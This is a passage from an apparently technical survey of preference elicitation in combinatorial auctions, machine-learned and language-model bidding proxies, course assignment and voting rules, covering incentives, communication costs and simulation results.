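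The elicitor's questions can leak information to bidder 2 even if it overhears nothing. If bidder 1 says 10 and the elicitor therefore asks bidder 2 whether the item is worth more than 10 to it, the question reveals bidder 1's answer. In a rank search, a bidder asked to name its second choice learns that the bidders' favourite bundles overlap. In an ascending auction, a rising price shows that somebody else still wants the item.

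Such leaks don't break an ex post equilibrium, in which truthful answers remain best even for a bidder who knows every other valuation. But they can leave a bidder with nothing to lose by lying. Suppose the demand queries at 3.5 and 5 have settled the allocation, and the elicitor then asks bidder 2 how much A would add to its value for B. The true answer is 3. If bidder 2 knows that the allocation is final, it can say 3.5, which is consistent with its earlier choice, and raise a rival's payment without reducing its own payoff. In Parkes's auction, bidders aren't told when the second phase has begun.

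Leaks do more damage under the weaker standard of Bayesian equilibrium, where truthful answers only have to be best on average, given what each party believes about the others. Fadel and Segal describe an expert who will report honestly to a manager as long as the expert doesn't know the manager's goal. If the manager announced the goal first, the expert could send an exponentially shorter message, but would then slant the advice. If the goal stays secret, the expert has to report almost everything they know.

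Authors make different claims about truthfulness in elicitation. Conen and Sandholm call their mechanism incentive compatible without naming an equilibrium. Its questions depend on earlier answers, so the general argument for VCG payments supports an ex post equilibrium. Parkes states that truthful bidding is a bidder's best strategy when the others bid truthfully, and that it becomes a dominant strategy only if the rules force everyone's bids to stay consistent with some fixed valuation throughout.

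Matsushima (2015), in *Connected Price Dynamics with Revealed Preferences and Auctioneer's Discretion*, claims that truthful answers are a dominant strategy in auctions with an activity rule, which requires all of a bidder's answers to be consistent with a single valuation. Parkes had already found that a bidder can get around this kind of check by watching the others before deciding which valuation to imitate. Bidder 2's plan in the single-item example would pass, because an answer of 9 fits one valuation and an answer of 0 fits another. Matsushima's claim therefore holds if bidders commit to a valuation at the start, but if they can wait, answering truthfully is only an ex post equilibrium.

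### The communication cost of incentives

Fadel and Segal asked how much more agents must communicate when they are selfish than when they are honest. In their simplest example, one agent reports its value for an object and the other says only whether its own value is higher. This finds the right winner with about half the communication of two full reports. But no payments can make the first agent truthful, because it would have to face a price close to the second agent's value, which the second agent never reveals.

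They also found a general upper limit on the communication needed. Each party can write down in advance how it would respond at every point in the procedure. A b-bit exchange then becomes one of at most 2^b − 1 bits, so 20 bits could become 1,048,575. With these complete plans, the elicitor can calculate payments that make truthful answers an ex post equilibrium, if any payments can do so for that outcome rule.

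Fadel and Segal knew of no case in which an ex post equilibrium came close to this limit. Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2008), in *Informational Overhead of Incentive Compatibility*, then constructed rules for choosing winners where computing payments multiplies communication by about n, assuming losers pay nothing. Later research showed that the increase can be exponential even with two parties, and that requiring a dominant strategy instead of an ex post equilibrium can add another exponential increase. But Dobzinski and Ron (2020), in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*, give efficient ways to compute payments in several important settings.

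An elicitor that maximises total value avoids the exponential increase. It can find the best allocation, ask each bidder what its own bundle is worth, and pay each bidder the sum of the others' answers. In the two-item auction, bidder 1 would receive 6 and bidder 2 would receive 4, so each would end up with 10, including the value of the item it wins. Both would want the total as high as possible, so neither would have a reason to lie. However, the elicitor would pay out 10 and collect nothing.

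VCG payments subtract V_−i from these subsidies. Subtracting 9 from bidder 1's subsidy of 6 leaves a charge of 3, and subtracting 8 from bidder 2's subsidy of 4 leaves a charge of 4. The extra questions about what would happen without each bidder therefore serve to recover the elicitor's money, and truthfulness doesn't depend on them.

For a single item, Babaioff and colleagues show that finding the winner and a VCG payment takes at most three times as much communication as finding the winner alone. The elicitor finds the highest bidder, removes that bidder, finds the highest of the rest, and asks this second bidder for its value. With two bidders, the relative increase in communication approaches zero as the values have more digits.

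Lahaie and Parkes instead counted the real numbers needed to verify an outcome announced by an all-knowing oracle. Verifying VCG payments as well adds nothing to this count for a single item, or for several different items when each bidder wants only one. It can add a lot when there are several units of the same item. Suppose there are ten identical items and each additional one is worth no more to a bidder than the last. A single price is enough to verify the best allocation, but with more than ten bidders, verifying the VCG payments takes ten numbers in the worst case. This happens when one bidder values every unit at 1 and each of the others wants one unit, which they value below 1. The first bidder should get all ten units, but its payment depends on what ten of the others would have paid.

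When there are several units of each of several different items, the increase can be (n − 1)-fold even for substitutes. Therefore, for some combinations of bidders, items and units, rerunning the procedure without each bidder in turn is close to the best any procedure can do.

### Payments from prices and choices

Matsushima works out when an auctioneer that only quotes prices has learned enough to set VCG payments. The auctioneer can quote each bidder separate prices for bundles, and the bidder names every bundle that ties for best at those prices. The prices may move gradually or return to earlier ones, but they can't jump to new ones. A bidder that switches from one bundle to another must therefore like both equally at some point, so the auctioneer can calculate the exact difference in value between any two bundles the bidder has named.

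The auctioneer then constructs a "representative" valuation for each bidder, which has the correct differences in value between the bundles the bidder has named and gives every other bundle the highest value consistent with the bidder's choices. Using these valuations, the auctioneer finds the best allocation for everyone and the best allocation with each bidder left out in turn. If the bidders have named all the bundles in these allocations, the auctioneer can stop, since the true valuations must give the same allocations and payments. Matsushima proves that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Bidders can check the condition themselves from the public record of prices and choices.

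In Matsushima's example with two items, bidder 1 values A at W, B at 1 and the pair at W + 100, while bidder 2 has the same values with A and B swapped. The auctioneer knows this pattern but not W, and starts by charging 100 for a single item and 200 for the pair.

- If W is 150, bidder 1 gains 50 from either A or the pair and names both. Bidder 2 names B and the pair. The auction ends immediately, and each bidder gets its preferred item for 200 − 100 = 100. Nobody has learned that W is 150, only that it is at least 100.
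- If W is 50, both bidders initially want nothing, so the auctioneer lowers the prices. When the pair costs 150, each bidder is indifferent between the pair and nothing. One of them gets the pair for 150, and their exact value for it becomes public.

The first case is quick because the auctioneer knew the pattern and could start at the right prices. Otherwise it would have to search for them, and the bidders would reveal more during the search.

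An earlier version, *Price-Based Combinatorial Auction Design* (Matsushima, 2010), shows that the auctioneer can stop sooner if bidders need to gain only on average. The auction begins with prices near zero, where every bidder wants everything. Each bidder pays the total value that the others lose compared with each of them getting everything, minus a constant that the auctioneer calculates from the probabilities of different valuations. The bidders then need to name only the bundles in the best allocation. The method requires their valuations to be statistically independent.

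Stopping sooner can leave a bidder worse off. Suppose three bidders value one item at 10, 8 and 6, and the constant is 5 for each. The winner pays 8 + 6 − 5 = 9. The second bidder pays 6 − 5 = 1 and the third pays 8 − 5 = 3, although neither gets anything. Under VCG, the winner would pay 8 and the losers nothing.

### Bids of limited precision

*A Study of Limited-Precision, Incremental Elicitation in Auctions* (Kress and Boutilier, 2004) examines auctions for one item in which bidders give rough answers and refine them only while they might still win. The item must go to a bidder who has clearly bid highest, only the winner may pay, and bidders must drop out once someone has outbid them. Under these rules, answering truthfully can be a dominant strategy only if winning later never costs less than winning earlier.

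This leads to a simple auction in which the auctioneer announces rising prices and each remaining bidder answers yes or no. Honest answers are a dominant strategy even if other bidders react to them. A bidder who says no leaves with nothing, and saying yes at a price below its value carries no risk. A false answer cannot bring a lower price later, as it could in the example with bidder 2's plan.

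The auctioneer can choose prices to balance the amount of communication against the risk of a poor result. If two bidders value the item at 0.6 and 0.7 and the price jumps from 0.5 to 0.75, both drop out and the item stays unsold. In simulations with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, Kress and Boutilier found that larger auctions needed fewer bits per bidder for the same average loss, because high early prices eliminated most bidders at once. They also designed a randomized version that always sells the item.

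Kress and Boutilier report earlier results by Blumrosen and Nisan for one-shot auctions in which each bidder chooses from k possible messages. For a fixed number of bidders, the best such auction loses at most an amount of total value proportional to 1/k². One extra bit per bidder doubles k, which cuts this limit by three quarters. Asking for the bits one at a time helps little, because a one-shot auction can match the result with at most twice the communication.

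### Prior knowledge in the payment rule

VCG payments can be very low when items are complements. In one of Parkes's examples, bidder 1 wants B and values it at 20, bidder 2 wants A and values it at 10, and bidder 3 would pay 15 for the pair. Bidders 1 and 2 win, but bidder 1 pays only 5 and bidder 2 pays nothing. Bidder 3 could fairly object that it offered three times what the winners pay in total. Payments are in the core if no group of bidders could make a different deal with the seller that they would all prefer. Several governments have used core payments to sell spectrum, although bidders can then sometimes gain by lying.

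*Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) uses what the auctioneer already knows about valuations to raise payments without encouraging bidders to lie. The auctioneer compares the outcome with one in which bidder i has the weakest valuation consistent with the auctioneer's prior knowledge, rather than one in which bidder i is absent. Suppose the auctioneer in the two-item auction knows that A is worth at least 3.5 to bidder 1. If A were worth exactly 3.5 to bidder 1, the best total would be 3.5 + 6 = 9.5, so bidder 1 pays 9.5 − 6 = 3.5 instead of 3. If the auctioneer knew only that A was worth at least 2, the payment would stay at 3, because with a value of 2, giving both items to bidder 2 would still be better than the split.

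Telling the truth remains a dominant strategy because the comparison doesn't depend on what bidder i says. When the possible valuations form a closed, convex set, no other truthful auction that finds the best allocation and never makes a bidder worse off can raise more money.

Prasad and colleagues give an example with three items in which bidders 1, 2 and 3 each win one item they value at 20. Seven losing bidders offer smaller amounts for single items, pairs or all three. The auctioneer knows in advance that bidder 2's value for its item is at least 17 and bidder 3's is at least 15.

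| Payment rule | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Lowest-revenue core payments nearest to VCG | 14 | 14 | 13 | 41 |
| VCG with known minimums | 10 | 17 | 15 | 42 |
| Lowest-revenue core payments above these | 11 | 17 | 15 | 43 |

The payments in the third row are just outside the core, because a losing bidder offered 28 for the items that bidders 1 and 2 get for a total of 27. Raising bidder 1's payment by 1 puts the payments in the core. By lying, a bidder can gain at most its core payment minus its truthful payment. For the three winners, these maximum gains total 11 under the ordinary core rule but only 1 under the new one.

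These auctions use sealed bids, so the prior knowledge improves the prices without reducing the number of values bidders report. The knowledge also has to be correct. If bidder 2 actually valued its item at only 12, it would still win and have to pay 17.

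## Machine-learned valuations and language-model proxies

In Canada's 2014 spectrum auction, each bidder could bid on at most 500 of the 2^98 possible bundles. For unrestricted valuations, no auction can guarantee an optimal allocation under such a limit. Some designers have therefore given up on proving optimality. They ask bidders a fixed number of questions, use machine learning to select the questions, and then choose the best allocation found. The evidence for these auctions comes from simulations, in which they often achieve more than 90% of the maximum total value.

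### An auction guided by predictions

Brero, Lubin and Seuken (2018), in *Combinatorial Auctions via Machine Learning-based Preference Elicitation*, built their auction around the following loop:

1. Ask each bidder to value some randomly chosen bundles.
2. Fit a separate model to each bidder's answers, which gives a predicted value for every bundle.
3. Find the allocation with the highest predicted total.
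4. Ask each bidder what its bundle in that allocation is worth, unless it has already answered.
5. Go back to step 2. Stop when the bidders have already valued every bundle in the predicted best allocation, or when they reach the query limit.
6. Choose the best allocation that uses only bundles the bidders have valued.

The loop resembles Lahaie and Parkes's procedure, but it can stop without the bidders accepting an offer at stated prices. The predictions affect only the choice of questions, so a wrong one can waste a question but can't make anyone win a bundle. *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026), which applies elicitation to trading between financial institutions, also notes that a design can use models to choose questions and still allocate based on reported information.

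In the two-item auction, the loop can stop too soon. Suppose the elicitor first asks about AB, which bidder 1 values at 8 and bidder 2 at 9, and uses a model that divides each value evenly between the items. The model predicts that each item is worth 4 to bidder 1 and 4.5 to bidder 2, so giving both items to bidder 2 has a predicted total of 9, and either split has a predicted total of 8.5. Bidder 2 has already reported its value for AB, so the elicitor stops and misses the split worth 10. If bidder 2 had also reported at the start that B was worth 6, the predicted total for the best split would have been 10, and the elicitor would not have missed it.

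Brero and colleagues prove a limit on such losses. Let V(a) be the true total of an allocation a and Ṽ(a) its predicted total. If a* is the optimal allocation and ã is the predicted best, then

V(a*) − V(ã) = [V(a*) − Ṽ(a*)] + [Ṽ(a*) − Ṽ(ã)] + [Ṽ(ã) − V(ã)].

The middle term can't be positive, because ã has the highest predicted total. If the loop stops before the query limit and the model reproduces every reported value exactly, the last term is 0. The loss is then at most the amount by which the model underestimates the optimal allocation. In the example, this bound is 10 − 8.5 = 1.5, and the actual loss is 1. Overestimates do less harm because they lead the elicitor to ask a question that corrects them.

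An auctioneer can't calculate this limit during a real auction, because it depends on the true value of an allocation that the auctioneer may never have considered. Other methods stop early by using minimax regret, a worst-case loss that the elicitor can calculate from the answers so far.

Brero and colleagues tested the loop on simulated spectrum auctions, using a program that generates bidders with known valuations. In its "global synergy" auctions, a licence is worth more to a bidder who gets more of the licences it is interested in. In its "local synergy" auctions, the extra value comes from neighbouring licences. The "multi-region" auctions imitate large US and Canadian sales. The models gave each item a value and allowed for interactions between pairs of items. The last two columns show the total value as a percentage of the maximum.

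| Simulated auction | Items | Bidders | Query limit per bidder | Random questions | Questions chosen by the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergy | 18 | 7 | 50 | 68.8% | 98.5% |
| Local synergy | 18 | 6 | 50 | 62.5% | 93.5% |
| Multi-region | 98 | 10 | 100 | 51.5% | 93.3% |

The full auction sets payments by rerunning the loop once for each bidder, with that bidder left out. In the multi-region auctions, these extra runs raised the average number of queries to about 265 per bidder and the total value to 94.6%.

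*Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, by the same researchers, removed the early stop. If a bidder has already valued its bundle in the predicted best allocation, the elicitor looks for the next-best allocation that gives that bidder a new bundle, and continues until it reaches the query limit. With up to 500 queries per bidder, this design achieved 96.4% in the multi-region auctions, compared with 94.2% for the combinatorial clock auction, which governments have used to sell spectrum. The clock auction raises item prices until demand no longer exceeds supply, then lets bidders submit further bids on bundles of their choice. In the local synergy auctions, the clock auction did slightly better than the learned design, 99.9% against 99.6%, probably because most bidders there want few bundles and could list nearly all of them.

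The most accurate model was not always the most useful. In one test on local synergy auctions, a more flexible model had an average error of 11.5, compared with 15.1 for the model limited to pairs. But the flexible model's allocation achieved only 84.7% of the maximum, compared with 92.6% for the pairs model. The elicitor has to find the best predicted allocation hundreds of times during an auction, and the software kept running out of time with the flexible model.

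### Neural networks and uncertainty

In *Deep Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, Weissteiner and Seuken (2019) used small neural networks to make the models more flexible without making step 3 impractical. Each unit in these networks outputs the larger of 0 and a weighted sum of its inputs. A yes/no variable can record which of the two applies, so standard optimisation software can search for the best predicted allocation.

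Their networks raised the total from 96.0% to 97.7% in the local synergy auctions and from 94.6% to 95.0% in the multi-region auctions. But each bidder also had to answer more questions, 65 instead of 48 in the first case and 334 instead of 265 in the second. Weissteiner and Seuken acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gain in the multi-region auctions came from the networks. Of 100 local synergy auctions, 29 reached the optimum and two fell below 90%.

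A better model can still predict wrong values with high confidence for bundles unlike those in its training data. In *Bayesian Optimization-Based Combinatorial Assignment*, Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues (2022) point out that an elicitor that always asks about the predicted best allocation may keep returning to the same kind of bundle and never discover a better one. Their auction, BOCA, instead ranks allocations by an optimistic estimate, which is higher for bundles whose predicted values are less certain.

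In the two-item auction, the elicitor that stopped at 9 had only the values of AB, so the split could still have been worth up to 17. A sufficiently optimistic elicitor would have asked about the split. BOCA's networks build in free disposal, and Weissteiner and colleagues show that such a network can exactly represent each bundle's highest value consistent with the answers so far. Hudson and Sandholm's elicitor used these same upper bounds to prove outcomes optimal. BOCA uses them to help train a less extreme estimate, which usually leads to more useful questions but can't rule out an allocation.

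### Prices first, then values

All these designs begin with value queries about random bundles, which a bidder may never have considered. *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* describes ML-CCA, an auction that asks only demand queries with item prices. To train a bidder's model, the elicitor checks which bundle the model predicts the bidder would choose at the quoted prices. If the bidder chose a different one, the elicitor adjusts the model according to how much better off it wrongly predicted the bidder would be with the predicted bundle than with the chosen one. The elicitor then looks for prices at which predicted demand comes closest to supply.

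Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024) prove in *Prices, Bids, Values* that in some auctions, no number of demand queries with item prices can secure more than slightly over 50% of the maximum total value, even if bidders also report their exact values for every bundle they request. The bundles in the best allocation may not be anyone's first choice at any item prices, so nobody requests them.

Their auction, MLHCA, therefore asks 40 demand queries and then up to 60 value queries. The demand queries quickly direct the models towards bundles that bidders want, and the value queries can then cover bundles that bidders would never name in response to prices. In their experiments, the auction performed up to five percentage points worse when the order was reversed.

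But switching from one kind of question to the other can lead to a very bad allocation. Suppose bidder 1 would pay 100 for A and nothing for B, while bidder 2 would pay 6 for the pair and nothing for a single item. At prices of 2 for A and 10 for B, bidder 1 asks for A and bidder 2 asks for nothing. The elicitor now knows only that A is worth at least 2 to bidder 1. If it next asks bidder 2 to value the pair, bidder 2 answers 6. Since 6 is more than 2, an elicitor that had to stop there would give both items to bidder 2.

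MLHCA avoids this with what Soumalias and colleagues call a bridge bid. After the last demand query, the elicitor asks each bidder to value the bundle it would receive if the auction ended then. Here, bidder 1 would value A at 100. In the multi-region auctions, leaving out the bridge bid lowered the total by 7.3 percentage points, and the elicitor needed 20 value queries to recover.

The table shows Soumalias and colleagues' 2025 comparison of the designs after 100 queries per bidder, averaged over 50 auctions. MLHCA had the best result in every kind of auction they tested.

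| Simulated auction | MLHCA | BOCA | ML-CCA | Clock auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergy | 100.0% | not reported | 98.2% | 90.4% |
| Local synergy | 99.96% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| Multi-region | 95.2% | 92.2% | 93.1% | 92.5% |

The earlier figure of 96.4% for multi-region auctions isn't comparable, because that design allowed five times as many questions. Soumalias and colleagues estimate that two percentage points would have been worth over $100 million in the 2014 Canadian auction, which raised $5.27 billion. On the same scale, the 4.8% that MLHCA still loses would be about $250 million.

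MLHCA can occasionally prove that its allocation is efficient. If the bidders' requests at some prices use up every item exactly, those prices support the allocation and the auction stops. Otherwise it ends at the query limit without a certificate. Its designers reply that no practical auction of this size, including the clock auction, can guarantee one. That is a fair answer to anyone who prefers the clock auction, but the auctioneer still cannot tell whether a particular sale achieved 99% or 85% efficiency.

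### Incentives and imperfect answers

A bidder's answers affect the questions that the elicitor asks its rivals, which gives it a new reason to lie. In an example by Brero and colleagues, bidder 1 would pay 0.5 for A, for B or for both. Bidder 2 would pay 2 for B or for both, and nothing for A. Bidder 2 has reported only its value for the pair, and the model estimates that each item is worth 1 to it. If bidder 1 tells the truth, bidder 2 gets both items. If bidder 1 says that A is worth 1.1, giving A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 appears to be worth 2.1, so the elicitor asks bidder 2 about B and learns that it is worth 2. Bidder 1 then gets A for nothing. The lie also raises the true total value from 2 to 2.5, because it leads the elicitor to ask a question that the model's error would otherwise have prevented.

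The later version of the auction reduces such opportunities. It lets bidders volunteer values for a few bundles at the start, so they don't need to lie to draw attention to a bundle they want. Every round also includes questions about the best allocation with each bidder left out in turn, and the elicitor mixes these with the other questions so that bidders can't tell them apart. *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* proves that truthful answers are an ex post equilibrium if a bidder can't influence the total value the others could reach without it, and if the auction finds an optimal allocation when everyone is truthful. The second assumption does not generally hold in the multi-region auctions.

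The researchers also simulated a bidder who exaggerated its value for bundles it couldn't win, to lower its own payment. They gave this bidder information about its rivals that no real bidder would have. A large national bidder gained 1,859 on average by telling the truth and between 1,838 and 1,883 by exaggerating. The standard errors were about 95, so these differences could easily be due to chance, but the test would also have missed a modest real gain from exaggerating. The test covered one kind of lie by one bidder at a time.

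The simulated bidders in the main comparisons always know their exact values and best purchases, but people find these harder to work out. Laboratory studies by Scheffel and colleagues (2012) and Bichler and colleagues (2013) found that people answering demand queries tend to consider only a few bundles they had picked out beforehand, a habit that lost between 4% and 11% of the total value. Brero and colleagues cite these studies as a reason to prefer value queries. Soumalias and colleagues argue that demand queries are easier, at least compared with valuing random bundles. Their mixed design requires bidders to answer both kinds of query well.

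Brero and colleagues tested rough answers by having bidders give upper and lower bounds, typically a few percent away from the true value. The total fell from 98.5% to 96.3% in the global synergy auctions and from 93.3% to 85.8% in the multi-region ones. The second drop is larger than the differences between most of the designs in the table. The test was also lenient, because the program looked up the exact values before choosing the final allocation.

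The models may also fit the simulator better than they would fit a real market. Soumalias and colleagues tuned their models separately for each type of bidder in each kind of simulated auction. Brero and colleagues suggest that a real auctioneer could compare models using data from previous auctions. But those data cover only the bundles people bid on, and bidders' plans may have changed since.

### Proxies that ask in ordinary language

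A numerical model initially has no information about what the items are. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, already encodes facts such as that a tablet and its stylus go together and that few people need two scooters. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) uses this knowledge in proxies, programs that question a bidder and then deal with the auction on the bidder's behalf.

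Their auction is Lahaie and Parkes's procedure, with a proxy in place of each bidder's learner. As a baseline, Huang and colleagues used the classical learner for XOR bids. They then added features step by step:

- The first language-model proxy decides whether to ask a value query, ask a demand query or accept the offer for the bidder.
- The second also estimates the value of every bundle the bidder hasn't valued. It reduces these estimates by a quarter, because an estimate that is too high could make the bidder pay more than a bundle is worth to it.
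- The third begins with one open question, which the language model writes after reading a description of the auction.

The proxies were tested in nine auctions, each with three simulated bidders and six items, such as headphones and tablets, jams, or bikes and scooters. Another language model created each bidder. It wrote a description of someone's tastes and reason for buying, revised it for consistency, and added dollar values for some bundles and a rule for valuing the rest. The program calculated a value for every bundle from this description and used these values to answer the proxies' value and demand queries.

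| Proxy | Interactions per bidder to reach 75% of the maximum total |
|---|---|
| Classical learner | 10 |
| Language model chooses the questions | about 10 |
| It also estimates unasked values | 4 |
| It also asks an open question | 2 |

This is the basis for the claim that language-model proxies need only a fifth as many queries. Letting the language model choose the questions made almost no difference by itself. The reduction came from guessing values that the bidder hadn't given, and from asking an open question whose answer could cover many bundles. Counting interactions somewhat understates the effort of answering the open question, since writing a paragraph about one's tastes can take longer than naming a price.

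The saving also applies to a fairly low target of 75%, and an auctioneer who wants the best allocation needs more. For that goal, Huang and colleagues designed a hybrid proxy that behaves like the third proxy for its first ten exchanges with the auction and then switches to the classical learner, while its remaining guesses shrink by 5% each round. The hybrid improved quickly at first and eventually reached the optimal allocation. But the classical learner finished about ten rounds sooner when the task was to learn one bidder's valuation exactly.

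The hybrid also restores the proof of optimality that the other language-model proxies lose. If a proxy accepts on the bidder's behalf, its acceptance shows only the language model's prediction of what the bidder would accept. Once the classical learner takes over, the bidder answers the demand queries again, so a round in which every bidder accepts proves that the outcome is optimal, even if some of the proxy's guesses are still wrong.

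Huang and colleagues used the same small model from 2024, gpt-4o-mini, for the proxies and the simulated bidders. A proxy might guess a bidder's preferences more easily when the same model generated them. As a check, they had a model from another company interpret the descriptions, and its values were broadly similar. This shows that the descriptions are clear to language models, but real bidders' tastes may be less orderly and harder to put into words. Huang and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

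They also assume that bidders speak truthfully to their proxies. They reply to concerns about lying that many auctions in use aren't strategy-proof either, and that free-form language makes it hard even to define a profitable lie, which may discourage people from trying. But free-form language could equally make lies harder to detect. An auctioneer can check whether a bidder's demand answers are consistent, but a vague or slanted description of someone's tastes may not contradict anything.

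### A proxy for choosing courses

Universities face a similar problem when they assign places on courses, because students care about combinations. Wharton and Columbia Business School use Course Match, a system in which students enter a value for each course and adjustments for pairs of courses. In a laboratory study, Budish and Kessler found that students made little use of the adjustments and sometimes entered values that didn't match their preferences. A later design corrects some of these mistakes by asking students which of two schedules they prefer and training a neural network on their answers.

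In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer those comparisons instead. The student fills in the form and writes a description of what they want, such as two courses that complement each other or laboratory sessions in the morning. For each comparison, the proxy lists what the student would like about each schedule, identifies which courses complement or replace each other, and picks a schedule. It answers about 300 comparisons, and the neural network learns from the answers using a method that tolerates errors.

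In simulations with five courses per student, the proxy raised the value of a student's schedule by an average of 19.3% over the form alone, while twenty comparisons answered by the student raised it by 14.2%. This suggests that one description can replace 20 comparisons, but it doesn't clearly show that the proxy does better, because the 95% confidence interval for the proxy's gain runs from about 13% to 26%. About a quarter of the students ended up with a worse schedule than the form alone would have given them.

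The gain also depended on how many mistakes students made on the form. When Soumalias and colleagues halved the simulator's error settings, the gain fell to 3.9% and was no longer statistically significant. Every course had unlimited seats, so the experiment measured how well the system learned preferences but did not test what happens when students compete for them.

The proxy's answers matched the student's true preference about 72% of the time. Without the step-by-step comparison, accuracy fell to about 60% and most of the gain disappeared. To see how much accuracy matters, the researchers replaced the language model with a program that erred at random at a chosen rate.

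| Accuracy of the comparisons | Average change in schedule value | Students better off |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% | 84.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% | 71.9% |
| 60% | +4.3% | 52.9% |
| 55% | −14.2% | 26.1% |

In theory, the training method can recover a student's preferences if the proxy is right more than half the time. But a proxy that was right 55% of the time left most students worse off, although the researchers hadn't retuned the system for less accurate answers.

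Random errors at 70% accuracy also allowed a larger gain than the real language model achieved at about 72%, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. One plausible reason is that a language model's mistakes are not random. If it misreads a student's dislike of early classes, it will make the same mistake in every comparison that involves an early class, and more questions won't average it out.

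Soumalias and colleagues found that the proxy had particular trouble with numerical trade-offs, and they expect better models to help. They used small models for most of the experiments to save money. In a short trial with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model from 2024, accuracy rose above 80% before they ended the trial because of its cost. Today's models may well do better, but a language model wrote the descriptions in these tests from the student's exact preferences. A real student may leave out something important that even a better model couldn't recover.

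### Whether a model can stand in for a person

Soumalias and colleagues cite Park and colleagues (2024), who built language-model proxies from interviews with real people and found that the proxies matched those people's responses with 85% accuracy. This is encouraging, but an interview gives a model far more information than one paragraph does, and answering interview questions is different from comparing schedules that a student has never seen.

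*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports that auction formats rank in the same order whether the bidders are people or language models. A designer could use that result to decide which formats to test first. It doesn't show that a model can predict what a particular bidder wants, because errors about individual bidders can cancel out and leave the ranking unchanged.

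*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes experiments on a different part of a proxy's job, which is bidding once it knows the bidder's value. Three language-model bidders each receive a private value between 0 and 49, and the instructions vary in how they explain the auction and how to reason about it. Because the researchers know each value, they can see whether a model bids sensibly with it. A proxy for a real person has to work out the person's value before bidding, and an auctioneer who sees a poor bid can't tell which step went wrong.

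Wharton adopted Course Match after a laboratory comparison with the system it replaced. Soumalias and colleagues expect proxies to need equally careful study before any university relies on them.

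## Votes and shared plans, where no money changes hands

Many group decisions involve no payments, such as allocating course places to students, picking a club's venue, electing a mayor, or choosing a joint plan for a team of robots. The elicitor can't add up what each outcome is worth in money. Instead, a voting rule determines the winner from people's rankings of the candidates, and the elicitor tries to find that winner without asking everyone for a full ranking.

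### When the winner is certain

Suppose 101 voters are choosing between candidates A, B and C under plurality, which elects the candidate with the most first choices. The elicitor has asked 80 voters, of whom 46 chose A, 20 chose B and 14 chose C. Even if all 21 remaining voters chose B, B would have only 41 votes, so A has won and the elicitor need not ask them.

Lu and Boutilier (2020), in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, use two standard terms for votes with missing answers. A possible winner is a candidate who wins under at least one way of filling in those answers, and a necessary winner is one who wins under all of them. The elicitor can stop once there is a necessary winner, just as it can stop an auction once one outcome is known to be best.

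If the 80 votes had instead split 40, 26 and 14, the elicitor would have to continue, because B could still reach 47 and overtake A. C could reach only 35, so it could not win.

Under plurality, simple arithmetic shows whether there is a necessary winner. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) asked in *Vote Elicitation* whether other rules allow an equally easy check. They also asked how hard it is to find the smallest set of ballots that proves the result, even for an elicitor that already knows how everyone will vote.

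| Rule | Who wins | Easy to tell when to stop? | Easy to find the shortest proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first choices | Yes | Yes |
| Approval | Most voters approving | Yes | No |
| Borda | Most points, with m − 1 for a first place, m − 2 for a second, and so on | Yes | No |
| Copeland | Best record in head-to-head majority contests | Yes | No |
| Maximin | Most votes in its worst head-to-head contest | Yes | No |
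| Instant runoff | Last one left after repeatedly removing the candidate with the fewest first choices | No | Not analysed |

Here m is the number of candidates, and "no" means that the problem is NP-complete when m can grow.

For the first five rules, the elicitor can test whether B might still overtake A by assuming that every missing voter ranks B first and A last. No other ballots would help B more against A. If A still beats B, then B can't catch up, and the elicitor repeats the test for each of A's other rivals.

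This shortcut fails for instant-runoff voting, where each ballot passes to its next choice when its current candidate drops out. The missing voters might help B most by ranking some third candidate first, so that B meets a weaker opponent in the last round. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the check is NP-complete even when only one ballot is missing. If the number of candidates is fixed and all votes count equally, the elicitor can try every combination of missing ballots in polynomial time, but the number of combinations still grows quickly. With 21 ballots missing, there are 65,780 for three candidates and about 2 trillion for four.

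Knowing when to stop asking voters is hard under instant-runoff voting because the rule is hard to manipulate. The elicitor can't stop as long as the unasked voters could defeat the leader by working together, and checking whether they could is the same problem as planning a manipulation. People usually count this resistance to manipulation in the rule's favour, and *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (De Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026) lists it among the rule's attractions.

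The results in the table assume that each ballot is either complete or missing. Lu and Boutilier report that when voters have revealed only parts of their rankings, the check becomes intractable for Copeland too, but stays easy for Borda and maximin. Asking smaller questions to reduce voters' effort may therefore make the elicitor's computation harder.

### Planning the questions

A small approval vote shows why the shortest proof can be hard to find. Candidate W has six rivals. Two of the six voters approve only W, and the other four each approve W and three rivals. The elicitor wants to prove from four ballots that W wins outright.

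The elicitor should read the two ballots that name only W, plus two of the longer ballots that have no rival in common. W then has four approvals and each rival has one, so the two unread ballots can bring a rival to three at most. If the two longer ballots shared a rival, that rival would have two approvals and could still tie with W. Finding ballots with no common rival is easy when there are only four to choose from, but Conitzer and Sandholm use larger versions of this task to prove that the general problem is NP-complete.

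An elicitor may not need the shortest proof if a simple order of questions comes close. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (Shah and Yu, 2026) compares the number of next-best queries asked (first choice, then second, and so on) with the fewest that would have been enough, as in the work on matchings.

Under plurality, asking every voter for a first choice takes at most twice the minimum number of questions needed to prove who won. Any proof needs answers from at least half the voters, because otherwise the remaining majority could all prefer another candidate. Shah and Yu prove that no method can guarantee a better ratio.

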